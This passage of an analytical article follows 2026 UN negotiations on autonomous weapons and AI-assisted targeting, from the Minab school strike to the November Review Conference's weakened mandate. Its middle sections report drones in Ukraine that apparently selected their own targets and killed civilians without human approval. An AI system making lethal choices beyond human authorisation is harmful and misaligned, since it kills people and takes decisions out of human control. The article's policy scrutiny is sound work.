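US officials had told The New York Times that the mistake was a common human error in war. Völkerrechtsblog objected that human error may not be separable from the systems that process the intelligence people rely on. The objection is fair, but if the two can't be separated, campaigners can't attribute the error to AI either.

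The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Drone makers there told reporters in March that an operator always orders the final strike, which suggests that people were still exercising judgement, although some of the same companies wanted to rely on operators less. Karen Gibson, a retired general who once ran intelligence at CENTCOM, said that month that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", as Air Force Times reported. But a commander can be fully responsible for a decision he or she barely thought about.

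Autonomous weapons would reduce human judgement further almost by definition, because nobody approves the individual attack. Minab supports this point only by analogy. If officers failed to check a fixed building that had been in their records for years, a weapon that leaves no time for checking is unlikely to do better. The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks are much better evidence, but campaigners could not use either in March.

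The best objection is that people still make important decisions about an autonomous weapon before they launch it, such as where it may go, for how long and what it may attack. Warship crews have relied on automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades. Shooting at missiles over open water with a gun requires far less judgement than looking for people in a town with a drone, so the objection is much stronger for some autonomous weapons than for others. The Red Cross accepts this and wants to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

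The Minab strike gives the least support to the last step of the argument, that binding rules are needed. The United States already had a duty to verify the target, and the UN mission and many lawyers believe it failed to do so. Anyone who thinks existing law is sufficient can argue that the law was clear and the attacker broke it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike, and the United States might not have joined one.

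Supporters of a treaty can answer that a specific rule would leave an army less room to argue about what was feasible than the present duty to do "everything feasible". The Red Cross told the March session that the text should do more than restate existing law and add measures for the particular problems of autonomous weapons. Belgium's delegation warned against a "consensus spree", in which states delete one paragraph after another until nobody objects. It said that the "bubble" delegates had built "needs to produce something that connects with the real world".

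The case for acting soon depends mainly on Ukraine. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin in March that if governments waited, "We will be overtaken by technological developments". By the end of August, Ukrainian investigators had described a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target and killed three civilians. Chatham House thought a binding framework unlikely in the short term. It argued that armed forces should write rules for themselves, because an army that relies too much on AI will hit the wrong targets. That advice is sensible, but the Pentagon has dismantled most of its own civilian-harm teams.

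### From 40 states to 70

When the March session opened, more than 40 states supported starting negotiations based on the rolling text. By that Friday there were more than 70, according to Varella, after a group of African states and others joined the call. This increase, within days of the strike, was the clearest result of the week.

Nothing in the public record links the school strike to the African governments' joint move. Varella's account does not mention the school or indicate that any government cited it as a reason for joining. Groups of states also tend to agree their positions in advance, so a joint move in the first week of March may well have been in preparation before the war began. When the session closed, almost nothing had been published suggesting that AI was involved in the Minab strike.

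Many of the new supporters probably already wanted a treaty. According to The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, 156 states had backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025 that called for a binding instrument by the 2026 Review Conference. Agreeing to negotiate on a particular draft was therefore a smaller step for those governments than the rise from 40 to 70 supporters suggests.

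The group's schedule is a more likely explanation. It had only one session left before its mandate ended, and the Review Conference in November would decide what came next, so March was a good time to show that the draft had support. The war may still have made some delegates feel the matter was urgent. Showing that the strike changed votes would require finding a government that had withheld support, then changed its position and cited Minab as the reason.

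The larger number did not make agreement much easier, because the states with the strongest objections were not among the newcomers. The Singapore researchers Mei Ching Liu and Manoj Harjani attributed the deadlock to geopolitical tension and the interests of arms industries. Countries that only buy weapons had less to lose than exporters, which worried that the group's work could hamper innovation and access to technology, whether or not a particular strike was a mistake.

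### The August appeal and the September report

On 25 August, six days before the second session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint appeal similar to one they had made three years earlier. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people autonomously. They asked governments to begin negotiations at once and called the November conference "the clearest path available".

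The appeal did not seek a blanket ban, Associated Press noted. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross said it wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those designed to target people. It would limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons could operate, and how much force they could use.

When Gisel said that day that there was no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons, he was speaking only of weapons that target human beings. In the same briefing he said that armed forces had long used autonomous systems, for example to defend ships, and that these had caused casualties among combatants. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but it was probably looking for propane tanks. If so, it did not target the people it killed, and his statement could remain true even if investigators confirmed every detail of the attack. Neither he nor the UN official beside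 him would comment on the case.

Others cited Zaporizhzhia more freely. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern about the reports of autonomous drones, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written summary. During the September session, an article in Asia Times said that recent events in Ukraine had reinforced fears of a slide towards full autonomy. Ukraine had become the main example in the debate on autonomous weapons, and it fitted that debate better than Minab did.

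The session ended on 4 September with a report that every delegation accepted. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, calls it a "significant diplomatic breakthrough" because the group had finally agreed on a set of elements for an instrument, including a description of the weapons. But Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026) says in its Spanish headline that the UN defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, likewise reports that wording on human control and protection had been removed. These judgements are compatible, since delegations found it easier to agree on what an autonomous weapon is than on what people must do to control one.

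Even the agreed description leaves unclear what counts as part of a weapon system, which matters for software like Maven. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final version requires only that they are "operating together". Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one. In a modern network, a sensor may find a possible target, a program elsewhere may analyse it, and a third machine may attack it, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

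The new wording makes no difference to Minab, where people approved the target. But if a program like Maven sent targets to drones that attacked without human approval, it would be easier under the new wording to count the program as part of the weapon. Sari points out that states might then have to examine the program in the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, although that treaty does not bind the United States.

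The group also settled whether the description should cover weapons that only destroy objects. In March, according to Liu and Harjani, some states wanted to limit it to weapons that kill people. The final text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", so a drone that could only destroy unmanned equipment would probably fall outside the description.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

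The Review Conference opened on 16 November. That day, the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) presented researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument for a treaty, which drew on the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks. He thought governments had focused too much on human control and neglected what should happen when there is none, especially where nobody is watching. He proposed enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. This argument uses the two cases better than a general warning about killer robots would, because the lack of a data link in both attacks made it hard to find out what the drones had done and who should answer for it.

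Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 governments that supported negotiating one or were open to it (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Unlike the March count, this one included states that were merely open to the idea, so the rise of nearly 30 does not show that as many governments had changed their minds. The 98 were still a clear majority of the conference's 128 member states.

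The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, an American legal news service. Russia, which had blocked the agenda on the first day, argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised objections about procedure. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter report that clearly favours a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place in private, and Løvold reports some of it from conversations in the corridors. The table follows the wording as he describes it.

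| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument presumed to become a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
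| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The removal of "protocol" from the draft mattered more than Russia's later refusal to accept the word "negotiate", which got most of the attention. Binding rules under this convention take the form of protocols, so once the draft referred only to an instrument, it no longer committed anyone to write law, whatever verb was used. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours also mattered, because those words would at least have specified what the instrument should contain.

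Under the final decision, the Group of Governmental Experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The member states will also make that choice by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including these two countries.

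Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the old one, since it calls for an instrument rather than only elements of one, and the group could still turn that instrument into a protocol. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Van Rooijen said the delay put civilians at risk, and Elke Schwarz, the political theorist, said it called the whole negotiating framework into question.

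A protocol would have bound only the states that chose to join it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. But they probably still had reasons to resist it, because other countries can come to judge a state's weapons by a treaty it has rejected, and the treaty can make those weapons harder to sell abroad.

Governments that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the convention, as In den Bosch had warned in March. States banned anti-personnel landmines this way in the 1990s. Those governments would not need Russian or American consent and could agree on much stronger rules. But such a treaty would not bind the two countries whose weapons the campaigners cite most often, and a government that fears an invasion may withdraw from a ban on autonomous drones. Several European states have already left the landmine treaty because of the threat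 from Russia, as Le Poidevin noted.

### The June meeting and the call for a moratorium

Van Rooijen's statement after the conference referred to both autonomous weapons and "AI in the targeting cycle". The mandate of the convention's experts covers AI in targeting only when it is part of an autonomous weapon. Governments discussed AI in targeting at another meeting in Geneva in 2026, which got far less attention.

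From 15 to 17 June, UN member states and outside organisations held an "informal exchange" on AI in the military domain. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The General Assembly had asked for it in December 2025, before the war. Participants discussed Maven, among other systems. Many said that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and raise the risk of needless civilian deaths. Some also warned about AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

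Participants considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these measures. Russia opposed all binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, one of its founding members, made the strongest proposal. Human Rights Watch's briefing for the meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", including generative AI such as Claude. It also calls for armed forces to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until there were guarantees that the systems do not use unreliable data, that people can keep up with their speed and scale,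 and that users can trace and explain their outputs. The briefing expressly excludes autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

Minab fits this discussion much better than the talks on autonomous weapons, since the guarantees concern data quality, the pace of targeting and the tracing of recommendations. None of these depends on whether a missile can choose its own target. Disclosure would also have answered the question journalists and members of Congress have been asking since March.

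Human Rights Watch also argues that commanders who choose a targeting method for its speed remain responsible for the checks that the speed made impossible. The same principle would apply to a rushed target list that people had typed by hand.

A moratorium might not have saved the school, however. The false entry was in an ordinary database, and planners without Maven could have copied it onto a target list. A moratorium would have had the best chance of saving the school by slowing the military down, so that it listed fewer targets in the same time and left out a minor building in Minab.

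The proposed wording could also prohibit a safeguard. Since the strike, CENTCOM has started using AI to check whether the intelligence behind a target is still accurate. It is unclear whether a commander who abandons a target after such a check finds a problem has used AI as the "basis" for a targeting decision. A moratorium that covered only AI proposals to attack would allow these checks and still address the campaigners' main concern.

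The June meeting could not adopt a moratorium or any other measure. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly might do in the autumn. The assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, so no single country could stop it from asking governments to report how they use AI to select targets. But its resolutions on such matters are not binding, and the United States, which has the records on Minab, could decline to answer.
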